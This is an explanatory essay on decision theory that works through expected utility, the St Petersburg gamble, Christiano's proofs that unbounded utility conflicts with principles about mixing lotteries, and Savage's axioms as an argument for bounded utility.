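# Probability, utility and preferences about extremely large or infinite worlds

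## Preferences as probability times utility

Decision theory is the study of how a person's choices ought to fit with their beliefs and desires. Its standard form, expected utility theory, assigns two numbers to each possible outcome of an option, one for how likely it is (its probability) and one for how good it is (its utility). Someone following the theory multiplies the two numbers for each outcome, adds up the products, and prefers the option with the larger total. This works tolerably well for everyday choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella or buy insurance. It is less clear that probability times utility still describes preferences when the outcomes are whole worlds and some of those worlds may be enormous or infinite. A world here is a complete way things could be, including everything an agent might care about.

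### A small choice in numbers

Someone has run out of milk and can walk to one of two shops. The corner shop is close and has milk with probability 0.6. The supermarket is further off and has milk with probability 0.9. Give each result a number for how good it is:

| | the shop has milk | the shop has none |
|---|---|---|
| corner shop (short walk) | 10 | 2 |
| supermarket (long walk) | 8 | 0 |

The expected utility of the corner shop is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and that of the supermarket is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, so the supermarket is slightly better even though it is a longer walk.

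The numbers in the table are the utilities of outcomes. "Home with milk after a short walk" is shorthand for an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that most contemporary authors count every fact that matters to the chooser as part of the outcome, so a full description would cover the entire world. Writers leave out whatever the decision does not change. The ordinary theory therefore already treats outcomes as whole worlds.

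The walk to the corner shop can be described as a lottery or as an act. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, here 0.6 on milk after a short walk and 0.4 on no milk after a short walk. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, where the states are the things outside the chooser's control, here which shops have stock. If a kiosk across the road is just as near and just as likely to have milk, walking to the kiosk is the same lottery as walking to the shop but a different act, because the outcomes differ on days when only one of the two has milk. This difference matters little when there are only a few modest prizes, but it matters a good deal when the sums of probability times utility have infinitely many terms.

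### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get utilities like the 10, 8, 2 and 0 in the table from preferences alone. We assign 10 to the best outcome (milk, short walk) and 0 to the worst (no milk, long walk). Suppose the person finds milk after a long walk exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst. Milk after a long walk then has utility 8. If a short walk without getting milk is exactly as good as a lottery with only a 0.2 chance of the best outcome and the worst otherwise, it has utility 2.

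For this to give a consistent set of numbers, the preferences must obey four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each with the same third thing, in the same proportion, leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's.

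People dispute all four axioms. Continuity seems wrong to anyone who thinks that gaining ten dollars could never justify any risk of death, though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, the same people would accept the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with the item they started with and less money.

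According to the theorem, a person's preferences among lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes obey the four axioms exactly when one can assign each outcome a utility so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. These utilities are unique except for the choice of a unit and a zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. For example, multiplying every utility in the milk table by 10 and adding 50 gives the two walks scores of 118 and 122, and the supermarket still wins. But stretching the utilities unevenly can change the preferred lottery, even if the outcomes keep their order. If the utility of a short walk for nothing rises from 2 to 5, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the corner shop now scores 8 and wins. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, so calling one outcome's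 utility "large" is meaningless until one has fixed a unit.

Philosophers also disagree about whether utilities measure anything beyond preferences. Some take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others take it to be a convenient way of writing preferences down. On the second view, calling one world a million times better than another, with some third world set at zero, describes which gambles involving the three worlds a person would accept.

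The four axioms determine the utility of every outcome and every finite mixture of outcomes, but not the value of a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes, each with its own small probability. The essay *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* constructs an agent that obeys all the axioms but ranks some infinite lottery by a number unrelated to the average utility of its outcomes. This is possible because no finite amount of mixing produces such a lottery from single outcomes, so the axioms leave its value open. (The construction needs the axiom of choice, a standard but non-constructive assumption of set theory, so nobody could write out such an agent's preferences in full.) Extending the averaging rule to infinite lotteries is therefore an assumption beyond the theorem, though it may be the natural one to make.

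### Three claims in one formula

Factoring preferences into probability times utility, summed over worlds, involves at least three claims, and a person can give up one of them without obviously giving up the rest.

- The distribution claim: an option's value depends only on the probabilities it gives to outcomes. Acts that yield the same lottery are equally good.
- The averaging claim: that value is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities.
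- The separation claim: one can tell the belief part from the value part, so that the probability of a world and its utility are two facts about a person's attitude to it.

Someone who thinks a coin is fair but strictly prefers a prize on heads to the same prize on tails rejects the distribution claim. Many formal treatments assume the claim from the start. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), a post that set off much of the recent discussion of the subject, treats preferences as a relation between probability distributions over outcomes. In this framework, one cannot even state a preference for the bet on heads, because the two bets are the same distribution.

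The averaging claim can fail even when the distribution claim holds, as in a well-known case due to the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one ticket from a hundred. In the first choice, the options are $2,400 whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, the options are $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. If winning nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second requires the reverse, so no assignment of utilities fits both. These people may still care only about the probabilities of the prizes, which is consistent with the distribution claim.

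Separation is the least visible of the three. The usual way to find out which of two events someone thinks is more likely is to let them choose which event wins them a prize. This works only if the prize is equally valuable to them either way. Suppose the prize is an umbrella, worth 10 to its owner in the rain and 1 in dry weather, and the person choosing thinks the probability of rain is 0.3. Betting on rain is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and betting on dry weather is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so they bet on rain. An observer who assumed the umbrella was equally valuable in both cases would wrongly conclude that they expect rain. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which recovers both probabilities and utilities from preferences over acts, needs an assumption to exclude such cases. Richard Jeffrey's theory has no such assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational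 Choice: Expected Utility* explains that, as a result, probability and utility can be rescaled together without changing the preferences. The problem is harder for whole worlds because, unlike an umbrella, the same complete world cannot be a prize in two different worlds.

### Large, unbounded and infinite

Three different things go by the name of huge value, and arguments about one often do not carry over to another.

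Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who replied to Christiano's post, separates "cosmically" large numbers such as 10^100 from "mathematically" large ones such as 3^^^3. The multiple carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing about 7.6 trillion threes. Because 3^^^3 is still finite, a person whose utilities go no higher than 3^^^3 and no lower than some other finite number has bounded utility.

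Utility is unbounded when every outcome has a finite value but there is no finite upper limit on those values, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one. Changing the unit or zero point of a utility scale can't turn a bounded set of utilities into an unbounded one, so unboundedness is a real feature of someone's preferences. Christiano defines it without using a utility function. In his sense, someone has unbounded utility if there is always a prize good enough to make up for halving the odds again. He supposes a baseline outcome X0 and an endless sequence of others, X1, X2, X4, X8 and so on. X1 for certain is worse than a 1/2 chance of X2, which is worse than a 1/4 chance of X4, and so on, with X0 filling the remaining probability each time.

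A single outcome has infinite value if it is better than any finite amount of value. In Pascal's wager, the traditional example, eternal life with God has infinite value, so any chance of it outweighs every earthly loss. One such outcome is enough to violate continuity. Let A be worth 0, B worth 1 and C infinitely much. A mixture of A and C is worth more than B if C has any positive probability and less than B otherwise, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. Unbounded utility doesn't violate continuity in this way, because each outcome still has finite value. If C is worth 10^100, a mixture that gives C a probability of 1 in 10^100 is worth the same as B, and the same method works for any other finite value.

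Unbounded utility is compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as long as the lotteries have finitely many outcomes. If a world with n happy lives has utility n, for every n, and we rank these lotteries by expected utility, all four axioms hold. Only versions of the axioms that also cover lotteries with infinitely many outcomes force utility to be bounded, though some sources, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, omit this restriction.

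### The St Petersburg gamble

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the original puzzle in a letter of 1713, using a die. Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. It is named after St. Petersburg because Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in the journal of the academy there in 1738. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and if the first head comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n. In early versions the prizes were money, so one could object that a second million matters less than the first. Modern versions therefore use units of utility, so that each prize is by definition twice as good for the player as the one before.

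A head on the first flip has probability 1/2 and pays 2, which contributes 1 to the average. A head first on the second flip has probability 1/4 and pays 4, which contributes 1. So does every later term:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Without a limit on the number of flips, the sum passes every finite number. If the game stops after ten flips and pays nothing when no head has appeared, it is worth 10. With a limit of a thousand flips, it is worth 1,000. Yet the player wins 4 or less three times in four, and more than a thousand about once in 512 plays. Every possible prize is finite, so the player always wins less than the calculated value of the unlimited game.

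A half chance of the gamble, with nothing otherwise, halves every term, so the sum becomes 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, which also passes every finite number. By expected utility alone, a half chance of the gamble is as good as the gamble itself, and so is a one-in-a-billion chance. Hájek and Smithson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, call the paradox contagious for this reason. Suppose each of the two walks for milk carries a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting a stranger who offers the gamble and can honour it. Both walks then have infinite expected utility instead of 6.8 and 7.2, so expected utility no longer ranks one above the other.

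Expected utility can be infinite even without a coin-tossing game or a stranger's offer. Suppose a person is unsure how many people the world contains, and assigns probability 1/2 to two billion, 1/4 to four billion, 1/8 to eight billion and so on. If value is proportional to population, each possible world adds the equivalent of one billion lives to the expected value, and there are infinitely many such worlds, so the sum is infinite. The terms can also grow. If each larger world is a tenth as likely as the one before but has a thousand times as many people, it contributes a hundred times as much to the sum, so the least likely worlds on any finite list account for nearly all of that list's total. The sum is finite only if probabilities fall fast enough as populations grow. For example, if each doubling of the population is a third as likely as the last, starting with probability 2/3 for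 two billion, the expected population is four billion, even though the possible populations have no upper limit.

None of this requires an infinite world. In the comments on the essay *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining*, its author applies the same arithmetic to the size of a person's impact. A reader had objected that even in an infinite universe a person can affect only a finite region, since no influence travels faster than light. The author replied by asking whether anyone can name an upper limit on the size of that region with complete certainty. Without one, a person can consider a prospect that has probability 1/2^n of an impact of size 2^n, for every positive integer n. The impact is finite in every case, but its expected size is infinite.

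The gamble's infinite average implies that one should pay any finite price to play it once. Most people find this absurd, but it is not a contradiction. Deriving a contradiction requires further principles about how preferences behave when one gamble is a mixture of others, which Christiano's proofs add.

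## The proofs that unbounded value conflicts with probability-weighted choice

In two posts from February 2022, Christiano proved that unbounded utility contradicts several plausible principles about mixing lotteries. His proofs concern preferences between lotteries and do not assume a utility function, so measuring utility with more exotic numbers, such as the hyperreals, which include infinite quantities, does not avoid the contradiction. His earliest proofs do not even assume that preferences are transitive or that the person can compare every pair of lotteries. The utilities below only make the steps easier to follow.

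An expression such as 1/2 A + 1/2 B stands for a lottery in which a fair coin decides whether the person gets A or B. The plus sign combines the chances of outcomes, not their values. A single outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome for certain.

### A gamble that is better than itself

The simplest proof has three premises.

- Antisymmetry: nobody both prefers A to B and prefers B to A.
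- Unbounded utilities, as defined earlier: the baseline X0 is worse than an even chance of X0 or X1, X1 is worse than an even chance of X0 or X2, X2 is worse than an even chance of X0 or X4, and so on forever.
- Dominance over mixtures: take any list of lotteries, possibly an endless one, and mix them with probabilities that sum to 1. Replacing every lottery on the list with a better one makes the mixture better.

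The subscripts are only labels. Utilities of 0 for X0 and then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on would fit the second premise. An even chance of 0 or 3 is worth 1.5, which is more than 1, and each later step has the same proportions.

Now take the lottery

L = 1/2 X0 + 1/4 X1 + 1/8 X2 + 1/16 X4 + …

The half chance of X0 can be split into a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on, because 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. This gives exactly enough X0 to pair each prize with an equal chance of the baseline. The quarter chance of X1 goes with a quarter chance of X0, the eighth chance of X2 goes with an eighth chance of X0, and so on. Each pair is then an even gamble, and the same lottery can be written as

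L = 1/2 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X1) + 1/4 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X2) + 1/8 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X4) + …

Both ways of writing L are mixtures with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so we can compare them line by line. Utilities are in brackets.

| probability | L as first written | L after regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X0 (0) | even chance of X0 or X1 (0.5) |
| 1/4 | X1 (1) | even chance of X0 or X2 (1.5) |
| 1/8 | X2 (3) | even chance of X0 or X4 (4.5) |
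| 1/16 | X4 (9) | even chance of X0 or X8 (13.5) |

By the second premise, the right entry is better than the left entry in every row. By dominance, the right mixture is therefore better than the left one. But both mixtures are L, so L is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

The proof also works with smaller reductions in probability, so refusing ever to halve one's chances does little to avoid the conclusion. Suppose that for each outcome in the sequence, a 99 percent chance of some better outcome, with X0 otherwise, is preferable to the original outcome for certain. Then, by the same reasoning, a lottery that gives X0 a probability of 1/100 and makes each later outcome 0.99 times as likely as the one before is better than itself. Christiano notes that this version is close to an earlier argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas.

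A similar but weaker condition requires only that for every number n there is an outcome so good that a 1 in n chance of it beats X1. Someone could satisfy this with only three outcomes, X0, X1 and a heaven, by always preferring the lottery with the higher chance of heaven and breaking ties by the chance of X1. These preferences obey both antisymmetry and dominance. They avoid the contradiction because the sequence stops at heaven, since no outcome is good enough to justify halving one's chance of it. So the proof applies to unbounded utility but not to a single infinitely valuable outcome.

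People who want to keep unbounded utility often respond that two gambles with infinite expected utility are equally good or cannot be compared, so dominance fails for such gambles. Christiano finds the consequences unappealing. Someone who already expects infinite utility would not care about receiving an extra dollar in every possible world, or about doubling the probability of every good world. They would also have no preference between a 1 percent chance of a St Petersburg gamble with a 99 percent chance of a billion years of torture, and a 99 percent chance of the gamble with a 1 percent chance of the torture. Christiano concedes that his proof shows only that dominance must fail somewhere, not necessarily in this case.

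Another response is to ignore outcomes whose probability is very small, but this violates dominance even for mixtures of two lotteries. Suppose someone ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 percent. They prefer a 1.5 percent chance of an enormous prize to a certain dollar, and they also prefer a 1.5 percent chance of a different enormous prize to the dollar. But if a coin flip decides which of these two lotteries they get, each prize has a probability of 0.75 percent, so they ignore both and prefer the dollar.

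### Good and bad outcomes without limit

If there are arbitrarily bad outcomes as well as arbitrarily good ones, Christiano can use a weaker form of dominance, which compares a mixture of lotteries only with a single fixed outcome. If every lottery in the mixture is worse than that outcome, the mixture is worse too, and the same holds for "better". Someone could accept this principle even if they thought that infinitely good gambles were incomparable with one another.

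The outcomes now alternate between good and bad, and each is more than twice as important as the one before. Let the baseline X0 have utility 0, and consider this lottery:

| utility | probability | utility × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 1/4 | −0.75 |
| 9 | 1/8 | 1.125 |
| −27 | 1/16 | −1.6875 |
| 81 | 1/32 | 2.53125 |
| … | … | … |

We can first pair each good outcome with the bad one after it. The outcomes 1 and −3 have a combined probability of 3/4. Within that pair, 1 is twice as likely as −3, so the pair is a lottery worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−3) = −1/3. The next pair, 9 and −27, has probability 3/16 and is worth 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × (−27) = −3, and the one after that is worth −27. Every pair is worse than the baseline X0, and their probabilities 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on sum to 1. By weak dominance, the whole lottery is therefore worse than X0.

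Another grouping leaves the half chance of 1 on its own and pairs each bad outcome with the good one after it. The pair of −3 and 9 has probability 3/8 and is worth 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 9 = 1. The pair of −27 and 81 has probability 3/32 and is worth 9. Every group is better than the baseline, and the probabilities 1/2, 3/8, 3/32 and so on again sum to 1, so by weak dominance the lottery is better than X0. The lottery is therefore both better and worse than X0, which violates antisymmetry.

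We assumed utilities to calculate what each pair is worth, but Christiano assumes only the corresponding preferences. The person must think that a 2/3 chance of one outcome in the sequence and a 1/3 chance of the next is worse than X0 when the later outcome is bad, and better when it is good.

Supposing that a mixture of infinitely many lotteries might lose a little value would not avoid the conflict either. In the example, every group in the second pairing is worth at least 1, and every group in the first is worth −1/3 or less. Christiano points out that the proof still works with a weaker dominance principle. Under this principle, if every lottery in a mixture is better than some fixed outcome A, the mixture need only be better than every outcome worse than A.

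A person can avoid this proof by having unbounded utility in only one direction, for instance by believing in arbitrarily bad outcomes but not arbitrarily good ones. They can also believe in both and avoid it if no amount of one ever makes up for the other. Christiano's example is someone who minimises expected suffering first and uses expected pleasure only to break ties, and so can't have the alternating sequence of preferences. Few people who believe in unbounded value hold either view. They usually think that large enough goods can outweigh any given bad, and vice versa.

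### Outcomes that balance exactly

After writing these proofs, Christiano became somewhat more willing to imagine giving up dominance, including its weak form, so he added a proof based on indifference. This proof assumes that if a person is indifferent between X and each of any number of lotteries, they should also be indifferent between X and any mixture of those lotteries, which he calls a homogeneous mixture. This principle is not strictly weaker than weak dominance, but he finds it even stranger to reject.

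The proof uses a sequence in which each item is exactly twice as important as the last and has the opposite sign, such as 1, −2, 4, −8, 16. The items can be lotteries, so if an outcome is too extreme to balance exactly, one can mix it with some chance of X0. The probabilities are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the weighted utilities alternate between 0.5 and −0.5 forever.

If we pair each item with the one after it, starting from the beginning, the first pair is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0, and so is every later pair. The person is indifferent between X0 and each pair, so they are indifferent between X0 and the whole lottery. If we instead set aside the half chance of 1 and pair the remaining items, each pair is again worth 0, so the rest of the lottery is as good as X0. The whole lottery is then a half chance of something worth 1 and a half chance of something as good as X0, so it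 ought to be better than X0.

The last step also needs transitivity and a premise Christiano calls intermediate mixtures, which says that if B is better than A, an even chance of A or B is better than A and worse than B. Both premises concern only a few lotteries at a time. The principle of indifference is the only one here that concerns infinitely many. Someone who believes that infinitely good gambles are all equally good has no obvious reason to object to it, since no lottery in any of the pairs is infinitely good or bad.

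### Weaker conditions in the follow-up post

The proof that L is better than itself depends on strict preference. A weaker dominance principle says only that replacing every part of a mixture with something at least as good leaves the mixture at least as good. Under this principle, the same regrouping shows only that L is at least as good as itself, which is true of any lottery. In the follow-up post, Christiano derives a contradiction from the weaker principle using only good outcomes. The four conditions are unbounded utilities, intermediate mixtures (for any probability between 0 and 1), transitivity and the weaker dominance principle, which he calls very weak dominance in one place and weak lottery-lottery dominance in another.

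The lottery has to give the large prizes more probability than L does. In the lottery G, X0 has probability 1/3 and each later outcome is two-thirds as likely as the one before. Christiano turns G into a second lottery, H, in two steps, neither of which makes the lottery better.

| | X0 | X1 | X2 | X4 | later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | 8/81 | each 2/3 as likely as the last |
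| after step one | 5/9 | 0 | 4/27 | 8/81 | the same |
| H | 1/9 | 8/27 | 16/81 | 32/243 | each 2/3 as likely as the last |

Step one replaces X1 with X0, which is worse. Step two pairs the chance of each remaining prize with an equal chance of X0 and swaps the pair for the previous prize in the sequence, which is worse than the pair. An even chance of X0 or X2 becomes X1 for certain, an even chance of X0 or X4 becomes X2 for certain, and so on. The swaps use up a 4/9 chance of X0 and leave a 1/9 chance. By very weak dominance and transitivity, G is at least as good as H.

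But every prize is 4/3 times as likely in H as in G, so G is equivalent to a 3/4 chance of H and a 1/4 chance of X0. (The chance of X1 is 3/4 × 8/27 = 2/9, and the chance of X0 is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3.) H is better than X0 because it gives a prize eight times in nine, although Christiano needs a little more arithmetic to derive this from the four conditions. By intermediate mixtures, G, as a mixture of the two, is worse than H, which contradicts the previous paragraph.

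This proof improves on the earlier one because its only principle about infinitely many lotteries, very weak dominance, doesn't require a strict preference. The strict preference comes from intermediate mixtures, a principle about mixing just two lotteries. Someone who treats all gambles with infinite expected utility as equally good can accept very weak dominance but must reject intermediate mixtures, because they have to say that a 3/4 chance of H, or even a one in a million chance, is as good as H. Christiano is willing to dismiss a theory for this reason alone, but he acknowledges that many theories have this consequence and that some readers will find it easier to accept than a failure of dominance. Objecting to tiny probabilities doesn't avoid the proof, since it applies intermediate mixtures only with probabilities of 3/4 and 8/9.

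In the comments on the follow-up, Christiano gives a less technical argument for a similar conclusion. Someone plays a St Petersburg gamble and sees the result, say 1,024. They may keep it or exchange it for a half chance of a new St Petersburg gamble. Even if the new game stops after 2,050 flips, the half chance is worth 1,025, so they exchange. They would exchange any other result too, because every result is finite and a long enough game is worth more than twice as much. Since they would exchange any result, they might as well exchange before looking. A half chance of the gamble then seems at least as good as the gamble itself. A reader added that someone could exploit such a person by letting them see each result and then charging a large fee for a new gamble, but only if the exploiter could offer prizes of unlimited size.

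When there are both good and bad outcomes, the follow-up does without intermediate mixtures as well. The remaining premises are transitivity, a two-sided form of unbounded utility, and the principle that a mixture of lotteries that are all at least as good as X is itself at least as good as X (and similarly for "at most as good"). To illustrate the proof, take the utilities 1, −2, 7, −14, 31 and so on, with the usual probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If we pair the outcomes from the start, every pair averages 0, since 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0 and 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × (−14) = 0, so the lottery is at most as good as an outcome worth 0. If we leave the 1 on its own and pair the rest, every pair averages 1, since 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 7 = 1 and 2/3 × (−14) + 1/3 × 31 = 1, so the lottery is at least as good as an outcome worth 1. By transitivity, an outcome worth 0 is at least as good as an outcome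 worth 1.

This proof is probably the hardest to resist by adjusting a principle. Anyone who keeps both unbounded utility in both directions and preferences over every lottery must accept either that preferences are not transitive or that a mixture of lotteries can fail to be at least as good as X even when each lottery in it is at least as good as X. Christiano thinks that someone who accepts either is no longer maximising expected utility, whatever numbers they assign to outcomes.

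### Whether the proofs rearrange a divergent series

The two pairings of 0.5, −0.75, 1.125 and so on look like a familiar mistake with infinite series. The sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … seems to equal 0 if we bracket it as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … and 1 if we bracket it as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …, so we can't bracket a divergent series however we like. One reader made this objection to Christiano's first post.

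The proofs regroup an infinite sum of probabilities, but none of them adds the utilities of infinitely many outcomes. Probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, so regrouping or reordering them does not change their total. For example, a half chance of X0 is the same as a quarter chance plus an eighth chance plus a sixteenth chance and so on.

Two machines could carry out the two pairings. The first selects a pair, with probability 3/4 for the pair of 1 and −3, 3/16 for the pair of 9 and −27, and so on. It then picks the first member of the pair with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The second machine either delivers 1 immediately, with probability 1/2, or selects one of the other pairs and picks from it in the same way. Both machines deliver 1 half the time, −3 a quarter of the time, 9 an eighth of the time, and so on, so someone who saw only the results could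 never tell which machine had produced them. But every pair the first machine can select is worse than the baseline, and everything the second can select at its first stage is better.

The objection does identify why the contradiction is possible. Suppose the utilities were 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, with the same probabilities. The weighted terms would be 0.5, −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625 and so on, which add up to 1/3 however they are paired. The pairing that starts with 1 and −1 has only positive groups. The pairing that leaves 1 on its own has one positive group followed by negative ones, so weak dominance does not imply that the lottery is worse than the baseline. When the weighted utilities converge to the same sum regardless of order, no two pairings can imply opposite rankings. Christiano concludes that preferences obeying his conditions cannot rank lotteries whose weighted utilities fail to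 converge in this way. The reader's rule against regrouping such sums would also leave these lotteries without a value, so it provides no way to choose between them.

### What one can give up

Every premise in these proofs has some appeal, but nobody can consistently accept all the premises of any one proof. The options are as follows.

- Unbounded utilities. Christiano thinks this is by far the easiest premise to drop. He also points out that it describes what a person wants, so it is unclear that someone who does want ever larger goods in this way can drop it because of a proof.
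- Dominance, or the similar principle for indifference, when a mixture has infinitely many parts. One can keep these principles for finite mixtures, though philosophers disagree about whether the reasons for the finite principles also support the infinite ones.
- Intermediate mixtures. Without it, one can say that a small chance of an infinitely good gamble is as good as the gamble itself. The last proof in the follow-up doesn't use this premise, so this is only enough for someone whose utilities are unbounded in one direction.
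- Antisymmetry or transitivity. Giving up antisymmetry means preferring A to B and B to A at once. Giving up transitivity leaves a person open to the circular trades described earlier.
- The distribution claim. All the proofs treat a lottery as the same object however it comes about, so a person who values the two machines differently is not caught by them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show that extending Bruno de Finetti's standard of coherent betting to St Petersburg gambles rules out indifference between some gambles with identical distributions.
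- Preferences over all lotteries. Soares at first called this an extra, unlisted assumption, namely that one can mix any infinite list of lotteries and still have something to compare. Christiano replied that he had stated it at the start of the post, and in an even stronger form, since he assumed preferences over completely arbitrary probability distributions. Soares accepted this but still doubted the assumption. One can restrict preferences to a smaller set of lotteries that leaves out the troublesome ones. Christiano suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility should go further and stop having preferences over lotteries at all. Such a person would compare uncertain states of affairs directly and would need some other way of representing their uncertainty.

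## Keeping the factorisation by bounding utility

Someone who gives up unbounded utility can keep every other premise in Christiano's proofs. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Then for any lottery, even one with infinitely many outcomes, the products of probability and utility add up to the same number between 0 and 1 in any order. So every lottery has an expected utility, and someone who ranks lotteries by it satisfies transitivity, intermediate mixtures and dominance over mixtures. They can also hold any beliefs about the size of the world.

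A bound also has a practical advantage. If a person ignores far-fetched possibilities with a combined probability of one in a million, the expected utility changes by at most one millionth of the range of possible utilities. Without a bound, the omitted possibilities could outweigh everything else.

As an example, give a world with N happy lives the utility

u(N) = N / (N + 10^11)

| happy lives | utility |
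|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.074 |
| 16 billion | 0.138 |
| 100 billion | 0.5 |
| 10^13 | 0.990 |
| 10^20 | 0.999999999 |
| 10^30 | less than 1 by one part in 10^19 |

Going from 8 billion lives to 16 billion nearly doubles the utility, while going from 10^20 to 10^30 adds about a billionth. The person from earlier, whose expected population was infinite and started with a half chance of two billion people, has an expected utility of only about 0.062, the same as 6.6 billion lives for certain.

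### Savage's axiom for infinitely many outcomes

Savage's axioms for rational preference, which predate Christiano's proofs by almost seventy years, also imply that utility is bounded. Savage starts with a person's ranking of acts and does not assume that the person has probabilities. Under one of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, the choice between two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. From this and five other axioms, he derives a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, such that the person ranks acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility.

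Acts with infinitely many outcomes need a seventh axiom, P7. Suppose that, given some event, a person finds act f at least as good as each outcome that act g could produce. Under P7, they also find f at least as good as g, given that event. The same holds with "at most as good" in place of "at least as good". The idea is that someone who would be happy to swap any result of g for f has no reason to prefer g before seeing the result.

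Peter Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) proves that the seven axioms together rule out unbounded utility. It is one of the works that Kosonen cites for the boundedness of utility in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025). In outline, Fishburn's proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose utility has no upper limit. Savage's axioms guarantee that one can divide the states into events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let f be an act that yields an outcome worth at least 2 on the first event, at least 4 on the second, at least 8 on the third and so on. This is a St Petersburg gamble or something better.
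2. f is better than any single outcome. Take an outcome worth 1,000, and compare it with a version of f that stops after 1,001 events and yields an outcome worth 0 otherwise. The shortened act has finitely many outcomes, so its value is its expected utility, which is at least 1,001. By P7 and the sure-thing principle, f is at least as good as the shortened act, because everything f could yield on the later events is better than the outcome worth 0. The same reasoning works for outcomes worth more than 1,000.
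3. Let g be the same as f, except that g yields a better outcome on the first event. Then g is better than f, since the two acts differ only where g does better.
4. Every outcome that g could yield is a single outcome, so by step 2, f is better than each of them. By P7, f is at least as good as g, which contradicts step 3.

A mirror image of the argument, with worse and worse outcomes, shows that utility has a lower limit.

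Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms have no counterpart to P7, so they leave the ranking of infinite lotteries open. Savage's theorem without P7 has the same gap. One can therefore have unbounded utility, or a guarantee that expected utility describes one's preferences over acts with infinitely many outcomes, but not both. Defenders of bounded utility think the guarantee matters more. Almost any real choice has infinitely many possible outcomes when described in full, so a utility function that is reliable only for acts with finitely many outcomes would be of little use. P7 also constrains preferences directly, and it is easy to see why someone would want to obey it, but less obvious why anyone should want unbounded utility.

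However, Savage's theorem doesn't independently support Christiano's conclusion. P7 is a dominance principle for infinitely many cases, and Savage assumes that a person can rank every act, however strange. A person who rejects either assumption in Christiano's proofs will probably reject it in Savage's theorem too. In Jeffrey's theory, a bound on utility has a drawback, because preferences then no longer determine a unique set of probabilities.

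### Where a bound could come from

The number 10^11 in the formula looks arbitrary, as would any other number. In the discussion that followed his post, Christiano appealed to his own preferences and did not try to derive a limit from anything deeper. Given two equally simple universes, one with 10^20 lives and one with 10^30, he cares about what happens in both. He might care twice as much about the larger one, or 1.000001 times as much, or equally, but he finds it implausible that he cares 10^10 times as much. But within any one universe, he thinks that twice as much flourishing is worth nearly twice as much.

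The formula u(N) does not fit this second preference, because it gives almost no value to doubling the number of lives in an already huge universe. Christiano gives no formula, but one that fits is L / (S + 10^11), where S is the number of lives a universe has room for and L is the number of happy lives it contains. In a universe with room for 10^20 lives, 10^19 happy lives are worth about 0.1 and twice as many are worth about 0.2. Full universes with room for 10^20 and 10^30 lives are both worth almost exactly 1, so each life counts for less in the larger one. Soares finds this counterintuitive, and Christiano regards it as a basic question about what one wants.

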